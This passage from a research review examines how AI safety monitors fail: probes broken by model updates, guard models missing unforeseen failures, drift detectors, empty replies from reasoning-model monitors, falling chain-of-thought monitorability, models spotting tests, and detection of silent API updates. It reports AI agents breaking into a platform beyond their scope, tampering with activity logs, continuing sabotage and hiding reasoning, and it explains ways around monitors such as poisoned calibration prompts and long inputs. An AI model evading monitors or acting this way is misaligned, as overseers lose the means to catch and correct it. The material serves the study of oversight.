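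Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run, lowered the AUC by five points or more in only 1.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%. The median falls for these two methods were only about four and six points respectively, but 14% of the comparisons after fine-tuning ended below an AUC of 70%. The AUC fell most for probes that detect private information and least for those that detect refusals.

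New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations but represented differently. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both models and learning a map from the new activations to the old. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined the threshold as well as the AUC across 16 updates between publicly available versions of language models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old version and kept that threshold for the new one. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, making 18 comparisons in total.

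The AUC never changed by more than 0.6 points, and every probe still worked by Duan's criteria. Yet the false-flag rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An update can increase the false-flag rate by raising every score, which pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. If the scores stay in the same order, the AUC doesn't change.

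Fine-tuning often damages a probe, but the evidence from real updates does not show total collapse. Even when an update leaves the probe's ranking of prompts intact, the old threshold can become wrong. An operator would probably notice if false flags jumped to 15%, but might miss a loss of ranking ability.

The best repair also depends on the fault. Mapping the new activations to the old ones preserved the AUC in Shire and Kim's tests but often left the false-flag rate far from its target. Resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts restored the rate in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. This requires no new labels, but the stored prompts must be trustworthy. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten prompts should score above the threshold. If an attacker plants ten high-scoring harmful prompts in the set, the threshold rises above the scores of nearly all other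 harmful prompts. In the tests, the probe then flagged less than 2% of those other prompts.

### Failures missing from the training data

Companies train their monitors on huge collections of known failures, which makes it difficult to test how a monitor handles unforeseen ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors and leaving some failures out of the training data. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

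The training set had about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, plus general examples of following instructions. The test sets covered seven failures that were absent from the training set. To check that they were absent, the researchers used a language model to search a sample of the training data for each failure. It usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of these were false positives. The general text originally used to train the underlying models may still have described such failures. The researchers argue that this matters less because guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, learn the distinction in later training.

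With each monitor set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations but, on average, only 31% of the unforeseen failures.

The researchers also added two anomaly detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations, allowing for how much these normally vary in each direction. The combined score was

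S = S_guard + λ · S_anomaly

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce the catch rate for familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures to choose it.

| Type of conversation | Guard model alone | With both anomaly detectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | 49.9% | 59.9% |
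| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming while aware of being tested | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With the detectors, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them. Using five guard models instead of one did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

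Every method tested caught less than 20% of the failures involving tools or insecure code. In the training data, function calls (the requests a model sends to its tools) always succeeded and were labeled safe, so the guard model had no examples of an assistant pretending that a failed call had succeeded. Perplexity helped little because only a few words in such a conversation are unusual, and averaging over all of them hides the difference. The linear Gemini probe failed on long prompts in much the same way. These results are discouraging for a developer who gives a chatbot new tools and keeps the old monitor.

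Anomaly detectors also flag inputs that are new but harmless. When the researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the average catch rate for unsafe conversations. An operator entering a new market could fix such a problem quickly if somebody looked at the flagged conversations and recognised them as harmless.

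More varied training data helped with some failures. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained one guard model on six of the new failures and tested it on the seventh. To see whether the variety itself mattered, they also trained a separate model on each of the six failures and counted a conversation as caught if any of these models flagged it. The single model caught 70% of scheming, compared with 36% for the separate models. For jailbreaks, the figures were 44% and 46%, so variety did not help.

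### Alarms and recalibration

If a monitor cannot cover every future condition, it may still be possible to detect a change and adjust. Leong tested this with four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 configurations. Each began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, mixed-language requests or public jailbreaks.

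The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores from a classifier with a fixed set of earlier ones. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, so D is the largest gap between the two distributions. The detector raised an alarm when D exceeded a threshold based on streams with no shift.

All 800 configurations eventually produced an alarm. But in 106 of them, the alarm came before the change, or the detector also raised one on a matching stream without any change. The other 694 (87%) counted as successful detections. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 40 prompts after the change. For paraphrased requests, the delay averaged 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small text classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, a much larger one based on a language model.

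The detections were fast, but traffic had gone from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in one step, which would be extraordinary for a real service. The experiment also did not test whether the classifiers had become less accurate. One source consisted of long texts with a harmful passage, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, so two-thirds of the supposedly harmful examples contained only harmless text. The detector was responding to the unfamiliar text that had surrounded the harmful passages.

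In a simulation with weaker contamination, the same detector caught at least 80% of shifts only once harmful prompts made up about 20% of traffic. Page's cumulative sum could detect a shift when 4% of prompts were harmful, but it took about 930 prompts to do so. Even 4% is 400 times the rate in the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful interactions per million.

A mixture of chat, code, creative writing and other harmless traffic also raised DeBERTa's false-alarm rate, from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Operators who calibrate on a clean benchmark may therefore get many alarms on the first day, even if no regime shift has occurred.

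Leong also tried to recalibrate the classifiers after an alarm, without using new labels. The method uses conformal prediction, in which a classifier gives a set of possible labels rather than a single one. Old examples with known labels determine how inclusive the sets must be to contain the correct label 90% of the time. If a set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains.

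After a shift, the method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic:

weight = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

It estimates this ratio by training another classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. For stability, it limits the weight to between 0.1 and 10. But if the new classifier separates the two groups perfectly, every old example gets the minimum weight of 0.1 because none resembles the new traffic. Equal weights have nearly the same effect as no weights, so the recalibration does almost nothing.

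When paraphrased harmful requests arrived, the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the correct label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and recalibration raised it to only 19%. Three of the four classifiers followed this pattern, and the software gave no error message. The exception was DeBERTa, which improved from 39.5% to 78.5%.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the old and new inputs harder to separate. On the public jailbreaks, the share of label sets containing the correct label then rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Some of this improvement may have come from the system abstaining by returning both labels, since such a set always contains the correct one. The study did not measure how often this happened. The change in inputs was also much more extreme than the method is designed for, because every old example was harmless and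 every new one counted as harmful.

### Monitors that return no answer

Some operators use reasoning models as monitors, and these can also stop working if the limit on output tokens is set too low. The limit usually includes the hidden reasoning the model does before its visible answer, so the model uses all its tokens before it gives a score.

Leong asked three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 100 prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 299 of the 300 requests and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

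The effect of an empty reply depends on how the surrounding software handles it. Leong's program initially treated empty replies as the highest possible risk, so 12 of the 31 models in an early comparison appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. A program that treated an empty reply as safe would let every attack through.

o3 answered half the time at a limit of 46 tokens for simple harmless questions and 117 tokens for harmful prompts with a string of machine-generated text attached. The experiment did not separate the effects of harmfulness, length and the added text. Still, a monitor whose limit was tested only on simple questions could return empty replies when it encountered attacks. Replacing an ordinary monitor with a reasoning model could cause the same problem if the operator kept the old limit. A simple remedy is for the software to count an empty reply as a monitor failure and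 raise an alarm.

### From a cause to a frequency

A controlled experiment can show that longer prompts or a model update cause a monitor to fail, because the researcher decides what changes. The researcher also decides how many cases of each kind to include, which affects the overall failure rate.

Duan's figure of 43% for LoRA gives equal weight to probes at six depths in each model, although an operator would normally choose the depth that worked best. The average catch rate in MOOD likewise gives equal weight to seven failures, although some may be far more common than others. Shire and Kim found that the false-flag rate doubled or halved in eight of nine comparisons in the first phase of their study, but in only three of nine in the second. The phases used different kinds of updates and prompt formats, and neither fraction is an estimate of how often updates cause this problem in commercial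 systems.

Usage can matter as much as the monitor's error rates. Suppose that 1% of cyberattack requests to a service are very long and the rest are short. With the miss rates of the original attention probe, the service would miss

0.99 × 10.0% + 0.01 × 87.9% ≈ 10.8%

of all attacks, hardly more than if every attack were short. If half the attacks were long, it would miss 49%. Attackers who discovered the weakness could bring about this change themselves, without any update to the model or the probe.

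## Capability jumps measured from one model generation to the next

After an update like those Duan tested, an operator can usually repair a probe, because the model's activations still contain the information the probe needs. A new generation of models, however, can remove the information a monitor depends on. The best-documented example involves the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Many monitors read this text for signs that an agent intends harm, and they can find those signs only if the model writes them down.

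### Why monitors read the chain of thought

A language model produces one token at a time, and in the standard design it does a limited amount of computation for each. Hard problems need more steps than this allows, so the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, as a person does in long division. A harmful plan that needs this many steps should therefore leave traces in the text, but one that needs only a few may leave none.

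*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes et al., 2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring models' chains of thought, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

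In one benchmark, a model has to spot sabotage by another AI agent. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, caught 99% of cases at a 1.5% false-positive rate when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but only 54% when it saw the actions alone. The older GPT-5.5 scored 99% and 56%, so Astra's greater capability did not make up for the missing reasoning. Both models had to judge without writing out any reasoning of their own, which may have lowered their scores.

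### Measuring what a model can do without writing

A model's unwritten-reasoning time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model solves with a 50% success rate without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe how they and their colleagues measured this horizon for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The full paper, *Think Fast*, appeared in June 2026.

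The team used 43 benchmarks on subjects including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and limits on the output format to make the models answer immediately. They also needed to know how long a person would take to answer each question with a calculator, pen and paper. They already had this data for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.

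They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log(t/h)))

Here t is the time a human needs for a question, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, although the 95% confidence interval ran from under a minute to about an hour. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. As a check that did not involve human times, the team counted the reasoning tokens another model, o3-mini, needed for each question, which gave a doubling time of 437 days. Extending the main trend gave a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

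When models could write out their reasoning, the length of software tasks they could complete doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as when they couldn't. Most of the progress since GPT-4 had therefore come from reasoning that a monitor could read, which was fairly good news for monitoring. Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looked like a test, but was probably too little for complex, long-term plans to gain power.

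The horizon measures what a model could do unseen, and the researchers do not claim that models actually hide their reasoning. The measured horizon may also be too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so they may do badly when tested that way. A model could also learn to encode reasoning in text that looks innocent, and an agent could do some unwritten reasoning before each of the many actions in a long task.

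### GPT-6 Astra and the failed forecast

The data behind the forecast ended in April 2026. Five months later, the researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks and put its horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Compared with GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, this is a jump of

log₂(15/3) ≈ 2.3 to log₂(40/3) ≈ 3.7 doublings

At one doubling every 373 days, the jump should have taken between 2.4 and 3.8 years. The trend implied a horizon of about 4 minutes for September 2026, and less than 6 minutes even at the fastest growth within the confidence interval. Astra passed the level forecast for 2028 about 16 months early and may already have passed the level forecast for 2030.

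The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump using mathematics problems. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the models tested earlier, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. That is an increase of about 2.7 doublings. In May, the institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

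The exact horizon in minutes is much less certain than the jump itself, because the test suite was nearly too easy for Astra. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. When a model solves nearly all the short tasks and the suite contains few long ones, the fitted curve is almost flat, so the data barely constrain where it crosses 50%. For the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the original method gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The steepness b was only 0.28, so an error of five percentage points in the success rate near the midpoint would double or halve that estimate.

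To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had saturated instead gave an estimate of 9 minutes, which is probably too low because this method discards the tasks Astra was best at. A commenter asked what evidence justified assuming these failures. The researchers replied that Astra still did badly on some much shorter puzzles, but acknowledged that the approach was not very principled.

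The horizon for 80% success depends much less on these choices. It was 60 seconds with the original method and 90 seconds with the imaginary benchmarks. The 40-minute figure is therefore less alarming than it looks for a developer worried about what a model can reliably do without writing, but there is no precise figure for what it can sometimes do.

Some of Astra's ability also depends on details of the prompt. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 as filler after each question raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers are irrelevant to the problem, but the model can apparently use the extra tokens for computation, and a monitor reading them would learn nothing about the solution.

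### What makes written reasoning less necessary

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for causes in how developers build models. It studies two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and controllability, which is how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. A model with more control over this text could, in principle, leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

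Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text, reasoned better without writing out their reasoning. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text generated by other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

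The link between perplexity and monitorability could provide an early warning, since a developer can measure perplexity before the later stages of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all the leading labs to publish how the two are related in their models. But a relationship measured on one architecture may not hold for the next. According to press reports that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation for each token. OpenAI disputes reporting that a new technique made Astra's reasoning less transparent. It accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says this was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

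Models' ability to control their chains of thought, or controllability, also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this and called it good news. Larger models did somewhat better, but controllability fell with more post-training. Six months later, Forkast reported that controllability had risen from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in its successor, Astra, for reasoning of the same length. The November study then found that reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, could increase controllability, although the March result would have led developers to expect more post-training to reduce it.

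Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The stage needs no labelled examples, and because it uses no monitor, the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of earlier training, all three improved. This is encouraging evidence that developers can make the written reasoning more informative, but it does not show that a model like Astra would again need to write out its reasoning on a 15-minute problem.

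### Better behaviour, less visibility

Astra's release led to a public argument. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the model's apparent ability to solve hard mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning was "extremely concerning". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both quotations appear in The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report how monitorable their models were and to consider this when deciding whether to deploy them.

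The two sides agree about much of the evidence. Pachocki told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. According to The Stack, he wrote shortly before the launch that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The two sides disagree about how much danger this creates in the meantime.

OpenAI mainly argues that Astra behaves better. After one of its models broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation and began monitoring the full record of the model's internal work, including its chains of thought. It stresses that the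 proxies in its November study are imperfect, since a model that can reason without writing may still write out its reasoning in practice.

One commenter on the new estimate argued that even four minutes of hidden planning was enough for a model to look for harmless-looking ways to investigate an escape. Another thought that, provided companies were reasonably competent, 15 to 60 minutes was too little to evade good monitors or carry out an ambitious plan. That commenter still found the trend extremely worrying.

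A fall from 48% to 0% is a substantial improvement in the behaviour OpenAI tested. But monitoring exists partly to catch failures that tests miss, so good test results cannot fully replace it.

There is also evidence that monitoring still works. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent in these cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that models had successfully tampered with their reasoning. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. Ifeng reported that recent models avoided monitors more often than earlier ones in some tests. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

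### A network that was supposed to last

The same generation of models also solved AISI's hardest test of hacking ability. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

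GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last "a lot longer".

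Eleven successes in 11 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the success rate under these conditions is above about 76%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions were favourable. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore don't show how often a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company. Even so, the change between generations was large, and an operator who had planned around GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities would have had to revise those plans.

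### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Researchers have argued for years about whether sudden jumps in ability are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed low over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, so extending the earlier results would not have predicted the rise.

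Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each part of an answer right with probability p, and only a completely correct answer counts, its score on an answer with L parts is roughly

score ≈ p^L

Suppose an attack on a network takes 50 steps and a single mistake ends it. A model that completes each step correctly 90% of the time succeeds in 0.5% of its attacks. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 61% of them, and at 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 95%. Steady progress on individual steps would look like a sudden jump in completed attacks. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, its improvement with model size became much smoother.

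This could explain part of the result on Zero Energy, where a run counts as a success only if the model completes the attack. It is a weaker explanation for the jump in unwritten reasoning, because most of those benchmarks require an answer of a single token. GPT-5.5 also had partial success on many of them already:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
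| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Predicting test cases for software | 54% | 98% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |

Across all 37 benchmarks, Astra's average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. This gain is compatible with a horizon five to thirteen times as long. On the curve with the imaginary benchmarks, a gain of about 10 points near the midpoint doubles the horizon, so 20 points amount to roughly two doublings.

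The choice of scale therefore affects how large the jump looks, but it does not explain why Astra departed from the trend, because the researchers had measured earlier generations on the same scale and found only about one doubling a year. Differences in the procedure might explain some of the jump. Astra received a new system prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, and it had one attempt at each question, whereas GPT-5.5 had eight. The researchers doubt that these differences matter much, and AISI's separate result on mathematics also makes it unlikely that they account for the whole jump.

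Even if the scoring did create the jump on Zero Energy, an operator would still have a problem, because a network that is safe from an attacker that completes 49 of 50 steps may not be safe from one that completes all 50. Partial credit can show that a model is getting close to completing every step. Time and cost can still show improvement after every run succeeds. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

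### Tests repeated at intervals

Suppose that a company considers its monitoring adequate until the unwritten-reasoning time horizon reaches 10 minutes. With GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes and one doubling every 373 days, it would expect to have

log₂(10/3) × 373 ≈ 650 days

If the company switched to Astra in September 2026, it would probably exceed the limit that same day, even though a test every six months would seem more than sufficient. Testing GPT-5.5 every week would not have helped, because that model had not changed. Whatever interval a safety framework sets, the company also has to test each new model before using it. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company starts using it internally.

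A company could also leave a larger margin. To stay safe through another jump like Astra's, it would have to act when the horizon was between a thirteenth and a fifth of the dangerous level. For a limit of 10 minutes, that means between 45 seconds and 2 minutes, and GPT-5.5 was already past this point. This rule would have given a warning in time, but it would have stopped the company from relying on chain-of-thought monitoring for a model that most researchers still considered monitorable. One jump is not enough to show whether a margin this large is usually necessary.

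New tests also take time to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, about as long as the gap between the last data in *Think Fast* and Astra's release. If institutes start building a harder test only after models have passed the old one, they may have no useful measurement for a generation. They can avoid this by preparing tests that current models fail completely, although these tests provide little information about a model's progress until it begins to succeed.

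### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested than it would in ordinary use. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

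If r is the share of trials in which a model suspects a test, the failure rate that the developer measures is

measured rate = r · f_suspecting + (1 − r) · f_unsuspecting

where the two values of f are the failure rates with and without suspicion. Suppose that a model never fails when it suspects a test but fails 5% of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 96% of trials, the measured rate is only 0.2%. A clean result from 1,000 trials would include only about 40 without suspicion. By the rule of 3/n, these would show only that the failure rate in such cases was below about 7.5%, rather than 0.3%.

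This is a pessimistic case. A model may consider whether a situation is a test without concluding that it is one, and suspicion may not change its behavior. It may also have the same suspicion during real work, which would make the test more representative.

However, the 96% includes only suspicion that AISI could detect. Ward and colleagues suggested that three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough to decide whether a scenario looked like an evaluation, and Astra's horizon is several times longer. As models write down less of their reasoning, a fall in recorded suspicion could mean either that they recognise fewer tests or that they no longer mention their suspicion.

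UK AISI tested whether models would undermine AI safety research. Two newer Claude models refused to help with this research much less often than earlier ones, but the institute could not rule out that this was because they recognised the test. When given a task in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to share this tendency. A newer model may therefore be less safe in some respects, and a test that it recognises may not reveal them.

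## What outside measurement of deployed systems has recorded

A developer knows when it replaces a model, but its customers may not. Most companies that build on a language model use it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. The provider can change the model's weights, its system prompt or the precision of its calculations while keeping the same product name. A change made without telling users is called a silent update.

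An outsider who suspects that a deployed system has changed has to find out whether it did, whether it became more or less safe, and whether the difference matters for a particular use. Detecting a change can now cost as little as a few cents a year. Measuring safety takes much more work, and even a real change may not matter to a given customer.

### One token at a time

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to a model by asking it for a single token. A model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. Most changes to a model's weights move these numbers at least slightly, even if the model still chooses the same token.

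The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because providers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different chips. The test therefore compares averages. The researchers send the letter "x" several times, record the log probabilities, and do the same again later. For each token i, they average the values in the earlier group (aᵢ) and in the later group (bᵢ). The test statistic is the average gap over all n tokens:

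S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, they pool all the replies, repeatedly split them at random into two new groups, and calculate S for each split. If the real S exceeds nearly all the random ones, the system has probably changed.

The method was tried on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some versions had extra training, while others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. Each test compared ten samples from the original model with ten from the altered version. One rival method used 100 algebra questions, and another, Model Equality Testing, compared 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

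| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 67.0% | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. The cost estimates assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours.

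The method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was harder for every method to detect, because one step of it changed a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### 37 unexplained changes

The team then monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model. After each request, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

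This rule is very strict, but the researchers had no way to confirm the changes they found. The observations total 42.8 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly checks. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks would have produced about 37 false alarms, as many as the total number of changes the study reported.

The strictness also made the live monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory test. An S of 1.0 corresponds to a typical token's probability rising or falling by a factor of about 2.7. A small update could easily stay below this level. So could gradual drift, because it would hardly change the replies from one day to the next.

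The 37 suspected changes occurred on 29 endpoints at seven providers. These are the results for providers with at least 14 endpoints:

| Provider | Changes | Changes per year | Endpoints | Total years observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
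| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| All ten providers | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to be especially stable. The absence of large recorded changes on OpenAI's endpoints is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One change at Chutes was probably just a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens, because the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

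Log-probability tracking cannot distinguish an update that weakens a model's refusals from a switch to different chips. It could also miss a change to a separate safety filter, because the test's prompt, the letter "x", should not trigger the filter. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers could also evade the test by recognising the request and returning a stored answer.

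### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a cheaper way to monitor the other endpoints, using only the text that the model returns. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, to zero, so the model should always choose the most probable token. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny variations in the calculation can change which one the model chooses, so that repeated requests produce different answers.

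When a model's top tokens are tied, even a small change to its weights is likely to break the tie. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change provably grows without limit relative to the noise if the top tokens are tied, and disappears if they are not.

To find ties, they send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these prompts 50 times as a reference, and only three times at each later check. With one prompt that has two equally likely answers, all three replies would agree by chance a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the three replies would agree on every prompt only about once in a thousand checks.

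On the altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 90%, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only returned text reached 88% and cost $67 a year. On commercial services, the researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. They had chosen cheap endpoints, so the result may not carry over to the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token.

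The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog, which showed that on 29 January the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. This match is better evidence than an unexplained alarm, but the other seven changes had no such direct confirmation.

### Safety reports and the models they describe

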